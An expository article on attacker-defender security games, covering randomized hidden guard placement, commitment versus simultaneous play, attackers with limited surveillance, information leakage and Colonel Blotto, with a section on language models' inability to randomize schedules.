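# Reconnaissance and secrecy of defensive allocations in attacker-defender games

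## What an attacker can know, and why hidden random placement helps

An attacker-defender game is a mathematical model of a conflict in which one side protects a set of targets and the other chooses which to attack. Economists, computer scientists and military analysts use these games to plan airport checkpoints and coast guard patrols, assign armed marshals to flights, and place intrusion sensors in computer networks. The defender rarely has enough resources to protect every target at once, so an attacker who learns which targets are unprotected can attack those.

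Defenders often choose at random what to protect and keep the outcome secret. Los Angeles International Airport adopted this approach for road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs, and the US Federal Air Marshals for their flights, both using software described in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011). How well it works depends on what the attacker learns. He may learn how the defender makes her choices, what she has chosen today, or how many resources she has, and some of these discoveries harm her much more than others. Which of them he can make also determines how much she would lose to an attacker, human or AI, with far better reconnaissance than defenders are used to.

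### Targets, placements and coverage

The basic model is the security game, which Xu (2016) sets out in *The Mysteries of Security Games*. A target is anything the attacker can strike and the defender can cover, such as a terminal, a flight or a server. The defender has k guards (patrols, sensors or any other defensive resource) for n targets, with k smaller than n. A placement, which game theorists call a pure strategy, is where the guards are at a given time. If every guard can cover any target, then any set of k targets is a possible placement, and the Los Angeles checkpoints are roughly of this type. Air marshals have fewer possible placements because a marshal who flies out also needs a flight back.

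Placement odds (a mixed strategy) are the probabilities with which the defender draws each possible placement. A target's coverage is the probability that it has a guard, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the placements that include it. In a three-target example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender guards the first and second targets half of the time and the second and third the other half, so the coverages are 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

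The attacker strikes one target. Suppose an attack on target i leaves the defender with r if the target has a guard and with c, which is worse, if it has none. With coverage x, her expected result from an attack there is

x·r + (1 − x)·c.

This formula depends only on the coverage. Two quite different sets of placement odds are therefore equally good, as long as they give the same coverage and the attacker sees no guards before he strikes.

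In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. Xu's example is ticket inspection on a metro, where the fine is the evader's loss and the operator's gain. Terrorism fits this model less well, because an attacker may care far more than the defender does about a target's propaganda value. In the simplest zero-sum version, the payoffs depend only on whether the attack succeeds.

### Ten targets and three guards

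Suppose a defender has three guards for ten equally valuable targets, and a guard always stops an attack. An attacker who can see the placement picks one of the seven unguarded targets and succeeds every time, however the guards are arranged.

If the defender picks one of the 120 possible placements with equal probability and keeps it secret, an attack on any target succeeds 70% of the time, because each target is covered in 36 of the 120 placements, or 30%. The gain from randomization is how much better the defender does with a hidden random placement than with the best placement the attacker can see. In this example, the gain is 30 percentage points.

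She cannot push the attacker's chance of success below 70%. The ten coverages add up to three whatever odds she chooses, so at least one target has coverage of 30% or less, and an attacker who hits that target succeeds at least 70% of the time. Uneven coverage gives him a better chance. If one guard always stays at the same target and the other two rotate evenly among the remaining nine, each of those nine has coverage of two ninths, and an attack there succeeds 78% of the time. She does not need all 120 placements to keep coverage even. She could arrange the targets in a ring, always guard three neighbors, and choose only the starting point at random. Coverage is still 30% everywhere, and the two schemes differ only against an attacker who sees some of the guards.

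If a defender places k guards uniformly at random among n equal targets, with k < n, and hides the placement, an attacker succeeds with probability 1 − k/n. If he can see the placement, he attacks an unguarded target and always succeeds. Secrecy therefore lowers his success rate by k/n, which is all the protection the guards provide in this example. With nine guards and ten targets, he succeeds 10% of the time when the placement is hidden and 100% of the time when it is visible.

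That extreme result comes from making the targets equal. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues (2017) use the example of a police station with three districts, two worth 12 to an attacker and one worth 2. Attacking a patrolled district yields nothing. If the station has one patrol and places it visibly, the attacker can hit an unguarded rich district and gain 12. If the station instead chooses between the two rich districts with equal probability and hides the choice, his expected gain falls to 6. With two patrols, the station can visibly guard both rich districts, which limits the attacker to 2. The best hidden random placement lowers his expected gain only to 1.5. Randomization therefore reduces his gain by 6 with one patrol but by only 0.5 with two, because two visible patrols already push him toward a target of little value.

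Secrecy alone may not be enough, because an attacker can often anticipate a fixed placement by asking what he would protect in the defender's place. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that any adversary who can anticipate a deterministic allocation can exploit it. A fixed secret placement would hold the attacker to 70% if he picked his target blindly, but a uniform random draw holds him to at most 70% however he picks it.

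The practical objection to random placement is that organizations find it hard to carry out. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) restricts its defender to fixed placements for this reason, since company networks need clear decisions. The objection is fair for many institutions, but the airport and air marshal systems suggest that software can make the random draws for them.

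### The odds, the placement and the stock

An attacker who watches a site for weeks can learn the placement odds by counting how often each checkpoint is open. He still does not know the current placement because, as Xu notes, he has to plan his attack before the defender draws that day's placement. The usual model is commitment, in which the defender fixes her placement odds first, and the attacker learns them and responds. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that the defender must have no way to backtrack. Knowing the odds does not help the attacker in the ten-target example, since every target has the same coverage, and known odds are also harmless in a much wider class of games.

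Some attackers do not or cannot watch the defender, perhaps because information costs too much or the officers are undercover. Xu also put malware in this group, arguing that in 2016 it typically did not analyze a system's past behavior. The standard model of secrecy is simultaneous play, in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The attacker may still reason about what a sensible defender would do, but he has no observations to check that reasoning against.

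Knowledge of the current placement is another matter. An insider or a stolen roster can supply it, and in the ten-target example it takes the attacker from 70% to certainty. (He may also learn only part of it, with results somewhere in between.)

Game theorists call commitment models Stackelberg games, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, but they use the term in two senses. For Xu and for Korzhyk and colleagues, the attacker sees the odds of each deployment, while for Kouam and Rass he sees the deployment itself. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two as "mixed" and "pure" Stackelberg games. A claim that defenders do badly against a Stackelberg attacker can therefore be true in one sense and false in the other.

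Finally, an attacker may or may not know the defender's stock, meaning how many guards she has and how good they are. Plainclothes police and unmarked cars hide it. Guo and colleagues illustrate this uncertainty with a police station that has one patrol on some days and two on others. The stock matters even to an attacker who doesn't know where any guard is, because it affects whether he should attack at all. Suppose that in the ten-target example he loses as much when a guard stops him as he gains when he succeeds. He should then attack only if his chance of success is above one half. With three guards his chance is 70%, so he attacks, but with six it is 40%, so he doesn't.

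An attacker may also not know how effective each defense is. Three hidden guards leave the attacker a 70% chance of success if they stop every attack they face, but 85% if they stop only half. Lin and colleagues simulate sensors with base detection rates of 30%, 58% and 76%, depending on the type, so an intruder who has located one may still not know whether to risk walking past it.

### Why a revealed draw is worth nothing

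Randomizing helps only if the attacker chooses before he sees the result. For each placement P, let V(P) be what the defender gets when the attacker sees P and makes his best reply. If she draws placements with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, and he sees each draw, her expected result is

q₁·V(P₁) + q₂·V(P₂) + …

This is a weighted average, which cannot exceed its largest term, so the defender would do at least as well by choosing the best visible placement as by drawing one at random. Lin and colleagues state the argument in this form for sensor networks. The argument does not require a zero-sum game, equal targets or a single attack.

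If the defender hides the draw, the attacker must make one choice against all the placements she might have drawn. In the ten-target example, every placement leaves seven targets open, but each target is covered in at least one placement.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a defender who has one perfect sensor and two routes to watch, each leading to a different target. She loses 1 for each intrusion that gets through and gains 1 for each one the sensor catches. If the attacker sees the sensor, he takes the other route, and she gets −1. She still gets −1 if she places the sensor by coin toss and then lets him see it. If the result of the toss stays hidden, his best course is to try both routes at once, which this game allows. The sensor then catches one intrusion and misses the other, so she gets 0.

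Conitzer points out that in games that are not zero-sum, too, committing to odds differs from randomly choosing an action to commit to. In his example, the player who moves first gets 2 by committing to her best single action and almost 2.5 by committing to nearly even odds between two actions. If the other player sees which action was drawn before he moves, she can't get more than 2, whatever odds she chooses.

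Hiding which node is protected can make a large difference even in a tiny network. Kouam and Rass work through an example with six nodes, where the defender can protect only one. An intruder has an 80% chance of reaching the critical machine in time by either of two short routes, and a 35% chance by a long one. An intruder who sees which node is protected takes an open short route and succeeds 80% of the time. One who knows only that the protected node is equally likely to be any of four succeeds 60% of the time. With the same figures, the defender could do better by choosing with equal probability between the two nodes on the short routes. Either short route then gives the intruder a 40% chance, and the long one still gives 35%. This lowers the intruder's best chance by 40 percentage points, compared with 20 when the defender randomizes evenly over four nodes.

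### Many fronts: the Colonel Blotto game

In a security game, each target either has a guard or does not, and the attacker loses little by attacking. In the Colonel Blotto game, both sides divide a fixed budget of troops, money or computing power among several battlefields without seeing the other's allocation. Whoever puts more on a battlefield takes its whole value, and each side's result is the total value of the battlefields it wins. A placement is therefore a set of amounts, one for each battlefield. These amounts may be infinitely divisible or come in whole units. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) uses whole units.

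The French mathematician Émile Borel proposed the game in 1921, before John von Neumann proved the central theorem on zero-sum games. According to Paarporn and Marden, the name comes from a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force, in which Gross and Wagner solved the case of two battlefields and unequal armies. The economist Brian Roberson solved the case of three or more equally valuable battlefields and unequal armies in 2006. The game is hard to solve because each side can divide its forces in infinitely many ways, and the solution is nearly always a random mixture of them.

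Being observed hurts a defender who divides troops among fields as much as it hurts one who places guards. Suppose both sides have 100 troops and fight over three equal fields. If the opponent sees the defender's division, he concedes the field where she is strongest and outnumbers her on the other two, where she has at most 67 troops in total. She keeps one field. If neither side can see the other's division, Borel's random divisions guarantee her an average of half the total value, or one and a half fields.

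Most work on Blotto games assumes that each player knows the other's budget, the total stock of forces. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption in *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty*, which uses a variant where spending has to stay within the budget only on average. Chance gives one player a high or a low budget, and only that player knows which. The opponent has to use the same randomized strategy against both.

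## Attackers who know or learn the placement odds

Knowing the placement odds did not help the attacker in the ten-target example, and it does not help him in any other zero-sum game if the defender has chosen her odds well.

### Published odds in a zero-sum game

The police station in the earlier example has two patrols for three districts worth 12, 12 and 2. Its best placement odds put a patrol in each rich district 7/8 of the time and in the poor one 1/4 of the time. An attack on a rich district then yields 12 × 1/8 = 1.5 on average, and an attack on the poor one yields 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. Even an attacker who knows these odds can't get more than 1.5 on average.

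Now suppose the station keeps its odds secret, and the attacker knows only what the districts are worth. He can choose at random too, attacking each rich district with probability 1/8 and the poor one with probability 3/4. If the coverages are x₁, x₂ and x₃, he expects

(1/8)·12·(1 − x₁) + (1/8)·12·(1 − x₂) + (3/4)·2·(1 − x₃) = 1.5·(3 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

With two patrols in different districts, the coverages add up to 2, so he expects 1.5 whatever odds the station has chosen, and the station gains nothing by hiding them from him.

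Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this to every finite two-player zero-sum game. Each such game has a value, which is the expected payoff the attacker can secure without seeing the defender's odds and the most he can expect if she publishes her optimal odds. The defender therefore does equally well whether she commits to her odds first or both players move at once.

The theorem's guarantee holds only if the defender uses the right odds. If the station covered all three districts equally, at two thirds each, an attacker who learned this would hit a rich district for an expected payoff of 4. Keeping the odds secret can hide such a mistake, but a defender who uses the right odds does not need to keep them secret.

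### When the game is not zero-sum

Outside zero-sum games, a defender can gain from having the attacker know her odds. Korzhyk and colleagues show this with a game in which she chooses between actions a and b and he chooses between c and d. Action a gives her 1 against c and 3 against d, while b gives her 0 and 2. He wants to answer a with c and b with d. Under simultaneous play she always picks a, which is better for her by 1 whatever he does, so he picks c and she gets 1. If she can commit to playing a and b half the time each, he is indifferent, and if he settles the tie in her favor by playing d, she gets 2.5. (If he would not, she can tilt the odds very slightly toward b.)

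With the same assumption about ties, commitment never leaves the defender worse off than an equilibrium of simultaneous play, because she can always commit to the odds she would have played in that equilibrium. But the two models can recommend different odds, and she may not know whether anyone is watching.

In many security games the conflict disappears. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that a defender's equilibrium odds under simultaneous play are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff, whatever the defender's own payoffs are. In one of their examples, she has one guard for three targets that are equally attractive to the attacker, and she gains 1, 2 or 3 by catching him at the first, second or third. In equilibrium she still covers each target a third of the time, because he would avoid the third target if she favored it.

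They also prove that odds chosen for a watching attacker have this same property, if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Suppose a defender commits to odds that leave the attacker more than the minimum. She could switch to odds that hold him to the minimum, then reduce the coverage of the targets he used to attack until he just prefers them again. He now gets less from those targets than he did at first, so their coverage must be higher than it was. That makes her better off, so her original odds can't have been her best. The proof needs the condition on guards because, when she reduces coverage, she must be able to uncover one target without uncovering its neighbors.

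The condition holds at Los Angeles airport, because each checkpoint or dog team covers a single place. It fails for air marshals, because they fly whole tours. In principle, a marshal could fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but he would have to commit to not intervening if that flight were hijacked, and the attacker would have to believe him.

A four-target example shows how much can go wrong without the condition. One guard covers either the first two targets together or the last two together. The attacker gets 5 from the first target if it is open and 2 if it is guarded, 4 or 3 from the second, and never more than 1 from the others. The defender gets 9 from an attack on the first target if it is open and 10 if it is guarded, but −3 or −2 from an attack on the second. If the attacker is watching, she covers the first pair only half the time. Both of its targets then yield him 3.5, and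 if he breaks the tie in her favor by attacking the first, she gets 9.5. If he isn't watching, she has no reason to guard targets he will never attack, so she always covers the first pair. He then attacks the second target, and she gets −2. If the guard could also cover the second target alone, the defender would use the same strategy whether or not he was watching, guarding the second target every day and the first as well on two days out of three.

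Such cases seem to be rare when the attacker strikes once. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With a single attack, fewer than 6% of games had commitment odds that were not also equilibrium odds, and this share fell to zero as the number of possible tours grew.

Several simultaneous attacks cause much more trouble. Suppose one guard faces two attacks on three targets. An attack on the first target costs the defender 11 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. An attack on either of the others costs her 3 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. The attacker also finds the first target the most tempting. If he can see her odds, she guards it two thirds of the time, which is just enough to make him attack the other two instead, and she loses 5 on average. If he can't see them, he attacks the first target and one of the others.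 Guarding the first would save her only 1, so she splits her guard between the other two and loses 12.5 on average. A guard at the first target helps her almost entirely by deterring him, so he has to know about it.

Korzhyk and colleagues suggest a model for a defender who doesn't know whether she is watched. She commits to her odds, the attacker sees them with probability p, and she never learns whether he did. The model reduces to commitment at p = 1 and to simultaneous play at p = 0. For values in between, her best odds may differ from those in both cases. But if the commitment odds are also equilibrium odds in simultaneous play, they remain an equilibrium choice at every p, so a defender like the airport police doesn't need to know whether the attacker sees them.

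### The systems that assume a watcher

ARMOR and IRIS, the software behind the airport and air-marshal schedules, assume that the attacker knows the placement odds. In 2011 the US Transportation Security Administration was evaluating a third such system, GUARDS, for more than 400 airports. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) dates the first of these applications to 2007 and credits them to Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California. It also lists port patrols, fare inspection and patrols against poachers.

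The case for assuming that the attacker knows the odds is that the defender acts every day, so her record gives her a reputation for particular odds, which makes her commitment to them credible. Under this assumption, the attacker also has to know only her odds and not her payoffs, which he would need to work out if he couldn't observe her.

A defender can build a reputation only for what outsiders can see. If a guard chooses among one visible post and two hidden ones, people can learn how often she is at the visible post, but not how she divides her time between the hidden ones. In one of Conitzer's games with four actions, the first player gets 6.5 with full commitment, 2 with none, and 3.5 if the other player can tell only which pair an action came from. A police force that mixes uniformed and plainclothes officers probably also falls between full commitment and none.

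### Learning the odds from a few days of watching

Real attackers rarely know the odds exactly. In *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, An, Kempe and colleagues (2012) imagine an attacker who drives around the airport entrances on 20 days, notes which have checkpoints, and attacks a week later. Like Xu, they assume that he can't attack immediately after seeing a placement.

Their attacker starts with a prior belief, which gives each placement A a starting weight w(A), as though he had already seen it that many times. After watching for τ days, he estimates the probability of A as

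(days on which he saw A + w(A)) / (τ + the sum of all the starting weights).

The attacker estimates the placement odds by updating a Dirichlet prior. Each placement has a starting weight, every sighting of it adds 1, and its estimated probability is its share of the total weight. With two placements that each start at 1, a single sighting of the first raises its estimated probability from one half to two thirds. He then attacks whichever target looks best on these estimates.

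More observation doesn't always help the attacker. An and colleagues give a zero-sum example with one guard and two targets, worth 1 and 0.99, in which the attacker begins with equal weights. Let x be the probability that the guard is at the first target.

After one day of watching, the attacker attacks the target he saw unguarded. He attacks the second target with probability x and finds it unguarded with probability x, and he attacks the first with probability 1 − x and finds it unguarded with probability 1 − x. The defender's expected loss is therefore 0.99x² + (1 − x)², which reaches its minimum of 0.497 when x is just above one half.

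After two days, the attacker may have seen the guard once at each target. In that case he estimates that both targets are equally likely to be guarded, so he attacks the first because it is worth slightly more. The defender can exploit this by guarding the first target about 61% of the time, which lowers her expected loss to 0.469.

An attacker who knew her odds perfectly would also hold her to 0.497, so one day of watching gives him as much as full knowledge would, and a second day leaves him worse off. This happens only because she knows exactly how long he will watch and he takes his counts at face value. Her advantage disappears if he discovers that she guards the first target 61% of the time, because he then attacks the second and she loses 0.60. An and colleagues warn that such a strategy could backfire if the estimate of his watching time is slightly off.

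In their simulations of random games with payoffs between −100 and 100, a defender who prepared for one day of watching scored 41.0 points less than she could have when the attacker watched for ten. She fell 26.2 points short when she prepared for an attacker with full knowledge, and 5.4 points short when she prepared for nine days of watching. A rough guess at how long the attacker will watch is therefore better than assuming full knowledge, unless the guess is far too low.

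These gains come from an attacker who learns very slowly. The simulations' standard setup has five placements, each with a starting weight of 11. An attacker who sees the same placement ten days in a row still estimates its probability at only 21/65, or 32%. A person would surely suspect a pattern by then. An and colleagues found similar gains using payoffs from the real system for dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, but their attacker was also simulated.

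*Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013) models how long a sensible attacker would watch before attacking. After each day of surveillance, he compares attacking now with watching for another day, which reduces his payoff by λ to account for delay and the risk of arrest.

Another day of watching is worth less to the attacker as his evidence accumulates. If M is the largest difference between his payoffs from success and failure at any target, and W is the sum of his starting weights, then one more observation after τ days can raise his expected payoff by less than M/(τ + W). He attacks once this bound is below λ, the payoff he gives up for each day of watching, so he never watches for much longer than M/λ − W days and often stops far sooner. With M = 20, W = 5 and λ = 0.4, the limit is about 45 days. If λ falls to 0.04,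 the limit rises to about 495 days.

In the 2013 simulations, a defender who planned for this attacker did better than one who assumed that he made a fixed number of observations or knew the odds exactly. As the cost of watching fell, her odds moved toward those she would choose against a fully informed attacker. They would match at zero cost, because he would watch forever.

### What she gives up by assuming full knowledge

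Tailoring the odds to a half-informed attacker takes effort and a good guess about how long he has watched. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, ask how much a defender loses if she doesn't bother. Suppose the game is zero-sum, with payoffs between −1 and 1. She has m guards, each able to cover at most d targets at once, and the attacker has seen k placements. They prove that by planning for full knowledge she forgoes at most an amount of order

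√(ln(mdk)/k).

The proof has two parts. First, the full-knowledge odds guarantee the defender at least the value of the game against any attacker, since in a zero-sum game his mistakes can only help her. Second, no other odds can do much better against an attacker with many observations, because his estimates of the coverages will be close to the truth and he will choose nearly the best target. The total number of targets doesn't matter, because in k days he can see at most mdk different targets guarded. He has therefore never seen a guard at one or more of the mdk + 1 most valuable targets, and he has no reason to prefer any target worth less than that unguarded-looking one.

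"Almost optimal" describes the long run. The explicit bound in the proof is

2·√(ln(mdk + 1)/k) + 2/(mdk + 1),

which gives the following figures for three guards who each cover one target. The last column translates them into the attacker's chance of success, for a game in which a stopped attack is worth 1 to the defender and a successful one −1.

| Placements seen | Bound on what she forgoes | Percentage points of attack success |
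|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.94 | 47 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 3 |

With 20 days of watching, the bound is nearly half the payoff range. It takes about 3,750 observations, or ten years of daily visits, to bring it below 0.1. The true loss may be far smaller, but with a realistic number of observations the bound gives little evidence of that. The first part of the proof is more useful in practice, because it holds for any number of observations.

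Blum and colleagues also show that a defender can do worse by using the full-knowledge odds against an attacker who has watched only briefly. One of their constructions fits the example with ten targets and three guards. Suppose that six of the targets are worth slightly more than the other four and that the attacker has watched for two days. The defender can draw from four placements of three targets each, arranged so that each of the six targets appears in two placements and any two placements leave at least one of the six uncovered. After two days, the attacker has never seen a guard on at least one of the six, so he attacks it. That target is guarded half the time, so his chance of success is 50%, compared with about 70% under the full-knowledge odds. If he knew the odds, however, he would attack one of the four targets that never have a guard and succeed every time.

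With far more targets than guards, the same construction makes the gap almost half of the difference between a stopped and a successful attack. If each guard covers one target, it needs 3 guards when the attacker has made two observations, 126 for five and 92,378 for ten. Another construction works for any number of guards and observations. The defender favors her valuable targets by too little for k observations to reveal reliably, and gains roughly 0.16/√k. No general upper bound on the gap can therefore shrink faster than 1/√k, but at 20 observations 0.16/√k is about 0.035, far below the 0.94 in the table.

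The theorem fails outside zero-sum games, even if the attacker watches for a very long time. In a counterexample from Blum and colleagues, two targets are equally attractive to the attacker. The defender gets 1 for stopping an attack on the first and 0 for failing to, and she gets 0 and −1 on the second. The full-knowledge odds cover each target half the time, on the assumption that an indifferent attacker will choose the first. An attacker who relies on counts will instead attack whichever target he saw guarded less often, so she averages 0. If she guards the first target slightly less than half the time, an attacker who watches long enough will notice and attack it, and she gets nearly 0.5. The loss comes entirely from the tie, so a defender can avoid most of it by making her preferred target slightly more attractive than the theory requires.

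In a zero-sum game, suppose a defender already uses the placement odds that are best against an attacker who knows them. Her expected payoff will not fall below the value of the game if the attacker goes from 20 observations to 20,000, provided he learns only the odds. A defender who has been exploiting the attacker's ignorance may lose a great deal as he learns more.

### Schedules that only look random

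All these results assume that each placement is an independent random draw. If it isn't, an attacker who studies past placements may learn where the guards will be next as well as how often they are at each site.

Suppose the manager in the ten-target example thinks it looks careless to guard the same place two days in a row, so he always draws today's three targets from the seven that had no guard yesterday. Each target still has a guard 30% of the time over the long run, but an attack on any of yesterday's guarded targets is certain to succeed. An attacker has to act within a day to use this pattern, whereas a fixed rotation would let him plan weeks ahead.

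People are poor at choosing unpredictably. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, reviews laboratory games in which a group's combined choices come close to the equilibrium odds while individual players depart from them. Tennis players and soccer penalty takers, who face such choices often and for high stakes, do better. This evidence comes from games and sport, and guard rosters may be more or less predictable than the choices people make there.

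One of the games closely resembles the problem of a guard who wants to be where the attack comes. The first player wants to match the second player's choice, and the second wants to avoid a match. If the first player's prize for matching on one option rises, his equilibrium odds of choosing it stay at one half, because the second player's payoffs haven't changed. In a 2001 experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, however, 96% of people in the first role chose the option with the large prize. A guard who behaves like this is almost always at the target she most wants to defend, so an attacker who expects it goes to the other one.

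Organizations may now be tempted to ask a language model for the schedule. Foster gave the same game to six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When they reasoned before answering, they chose the high-prize option in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In many of the explanations Foster read, the models worked out the correct odds and then argued for a single choice. In one, the model wrote "But since I have to pick one" after noting that the equilibrium was a coin flip.

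Language models also fail to randomize correctly when they are given the odds. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to output "1" with probability 49% and "0" otherwise, and got "0" nearly every time. All eight models they tested switched abruptly from one answer to the other when the requested probability reached 50%. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro to its highest temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, had essentially no effect.

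Language models do no better when asked simply for a random number. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) asked a model 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. When they ruled out 42, the model gave 37 in 52% of its answers. When they asked for a number from 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97% of its answers.

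*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a wider range of tasks, covering 448 random processes. It drew 100 answers for each process and counted how often a statistical test failed to distinguish them from real outputs of the process. No model passed on more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed on 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on under 5%, both below a much smaller open model. Several otherwise strong models scored zero on shuffling a list of up to five items, which is close to what a duty roster requires.

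Showing a model its own past choices makes its overall split more even but the order of its choices more predictable. In Foster's test, five of the six models came close to an even split over ten decisions once they could see their record, but they did so by switching on 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. If one of these models placed a single guard at one of two equal targets each day, an attacker could strike the target guarded the day before and succeed 80% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% if a fair coin decided the placement. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each choice, so an observer who had seen the first nine choices could predict the tenth.

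An outside source of random numbers removes most of this error. When Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, their average error in following stated odds fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size. Yang and Zhang also report that models get the odds right when they write and run code for the draw.

Language models do not always use a random-number tool when the choice is theirs. Lingyu Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, found that they do not consistently or robustly recognize when they should randomize. In Foster's matching game, Gemma 4 drew a random number in 98% of decisions when the prizes were balanced, but in only 7% when one prize was larger. Even with the tool available, an opponent could gain an estimated 4% to 14% over the equilibrium payoff against four of the six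 models. When the right odds are known, Foster advises prescribing them and supplying the randomizing device. For a defender, this means computing the odds first, drawing the placement in ordinary software, and using the language model, if at all, to write up the result.

The defender also needs a source of randomness that the attacker can't copy. A human scheduler's habits show up only in the schedule, so the attacker has to watch the site to learn them. If the defender relies on a widely available language model, the attacker can send similar requests to the same model thousands of times at home and has almost no need to watch the site. Passwords generated by language models carry the same risk. The security company Irregular, in *Vibe Password Generation* (2026), found that GPT, Claude and Gemini all produced weak passwords, even when they looked strong, and according to TechSpot the company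 considers the flaw "unfixable by prompting or temperature adjustments." Ordinary software can also be predictable if it starts its random sequence from something guessable, such as the date, because anyone with the program can then reproduce the whole schedule. Dice or an operating system's cryptographic random number generator avoid the problem, as long as nobody redraws placements that don't look random enough.

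## When part of the current placement leaks

An attacker may know the placement odds and part of the current placement. For example, he may have walked past one checkpoint this morning or bribed one guard. Because the defender has limited resources, the attacker can use what he learns about one target to infer something about the others.

If the defender in the ten-target example draws uniformly and the attacker sees a guard at one target, only two guards remain for the other nine, so coverage there drops from 30% to 22%. The ring scheme, which always guards three adjacent targets, reveals far more. An attacker who sees one guard knows that the target on the opposite side of the ring is unguarded, so an attack there is certain to succeed.

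The defender can weaken this correlation by choosing better odds for each placement, but can't remove it. Suppose k guards always cover k different targets, and the attacker sees whether one target is guarded. The other targets' probabilities of being covered then add up to k − 1 if he sees a guard and k if he doesn't, so at least one of them must depend on what he saw.

### One leak among four targets

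*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) analyzes a zero-sum game with four targets and two guards. An attack on target 1 or 2 gives the defender 1 if the target is guarded and −2 if it isn't. An attack on target 3 or 4 gives her 2 if the target is guarded and −1 if it isn't. With no leak, she does best by guarding targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each. Her expected payoff is 2/3·1 + 1/3·(−2) = 0 from an attack on target 1 or 2 and 1/3·2 + 2/3·(−1) = 0 from an attack on target 3 or 4, so she expects 0 whichever target the attacker chooses.

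Now suppose the attacker always sees whether target 1 has a guard before he chooses. Her result then depends on which placements she mixes.

| Scheme | Placement odds | Coverage of targets 1 to 4 | Defender's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | 1 and 2: 2/3; 3 and 4: 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −4/3 |
| All pairs | 1 and 2: 10/27; 3 and 4: 1/27; each other pair: 4/27 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −8/9 |
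| Permanent guard at target 1 | 1 and 2: 5/9; 1 and 3: 2/9; 1 and 4: 2/9 | 1, 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 | −1/3 |

With fixed pairs, the attacker sees a guard at target 1 two thirds of the time. He then knows that targets 3 and 4 are open, and an attack on either gives the defender −1. The rest of the time he attacks target 1, which gives her −2. Her expected result is 2/3·(−1) + 1/3·(−2) = −4/3.

If she uses all six pairs, he learns less from seeing a guard at target 1. When target 1 has a guard, target 2 also has one with probability (10/27)/(18/27) = 5/9, and targets 3 and 4 each have one with probability 2/9. Attacking target 2 then gives her 5/9·1 + 4/9·(−2) = −1/3, and attacking target 3 or 4 gives her 2/9·2 + 7/9·(−1) = −1/3. Her expected result is 2/3·(−1/3) + 1/3·(−2) = −8/9. Three quarters of this loss comes from the days when target 1 has no guard and the attacker attacks it. No mix of pairs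 that leaves target 1 open a third of the time can avoid that part of the loss.

An optimal allocation for the defender keeps one guard permanently at target 1, so the attacker already knows what he will see there and learns nothing from the leak. The other guard covers target 2 five ninths of the time and targets 3 and 4 two ninths each, which again makes every attack on those three targets worth −1/3 to her.

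However, the permanent guard hurts the defender if target 1 turns out not to leak, because she gets −1/3 when she could have had 0. If target 2 leaks instead, she does even worse. With probability 5/9, the attacker sees a guard there and knows that targets 3 and 4 are open. With probability 4/9, he finds target 2 unguarded and attacks it. Her expected payoff is 5/9·(−1) + 4/9·(−2) = −13/9, which is worse than the −4/3 she would get from fixed pairs.

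### What a few answers are worth

A spy inside the organization could learn things that no single checkpoint reveals. In *Adversarial Leakage in Games*, Alon, Emek and colleagues study zero-sum games that each side either wins or loses, and let the attacker learn the answers to b yes-or-no questions about the placement. The attacker chooses the questions after learning the probability the defender gives each placement. If the defender wins with probability q when nothing leaks, one well-chosen question lowers that probability to at most q².

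The attacker first picks the attack that works best against the defender's placement odds, and she would survive it with probability at most q. He asks whether that attack would fail against today's placement. If it would, he picks the best attack against the placements that remain, which she again survives with probability at most q, so one question lowers her overall limit to q^2. Each further question squares the limit again, so after b questions she survives with probability at most q^(2^b).

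In the ten-target example q is 0.3, so if the attacker gets one yes-or-no answer about the placement, the defender has at most a 9% chance of stopping the attack. With two answers she has no chance, because three guards always leave at least one of targets 1 to 4 open, and two answers are enough for him to identify an open one. He would need seven answers to learn which of the 120 possible placements she is using.

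A very strong defense can withstand more leaked answers. If the defender loses with probability ε when nothing leaks, she still wins with probability at least 1 − 2^b·ε after b yes-or-no answers, even if she keeps her usual odds. Suppose she hides a key in one of 100 places and the attacker can search only one. She wins 99% of the time with no leak and at least 92% of the time after three answers, but seven answers are enough to find the key. She also does better if the attacker must fix his questions before she chooses her odds and she knows those questions. In some games with very many placements, she then loses almost nothing until the number of answers nears a threshold, but loses everything with slightly more answers than that.

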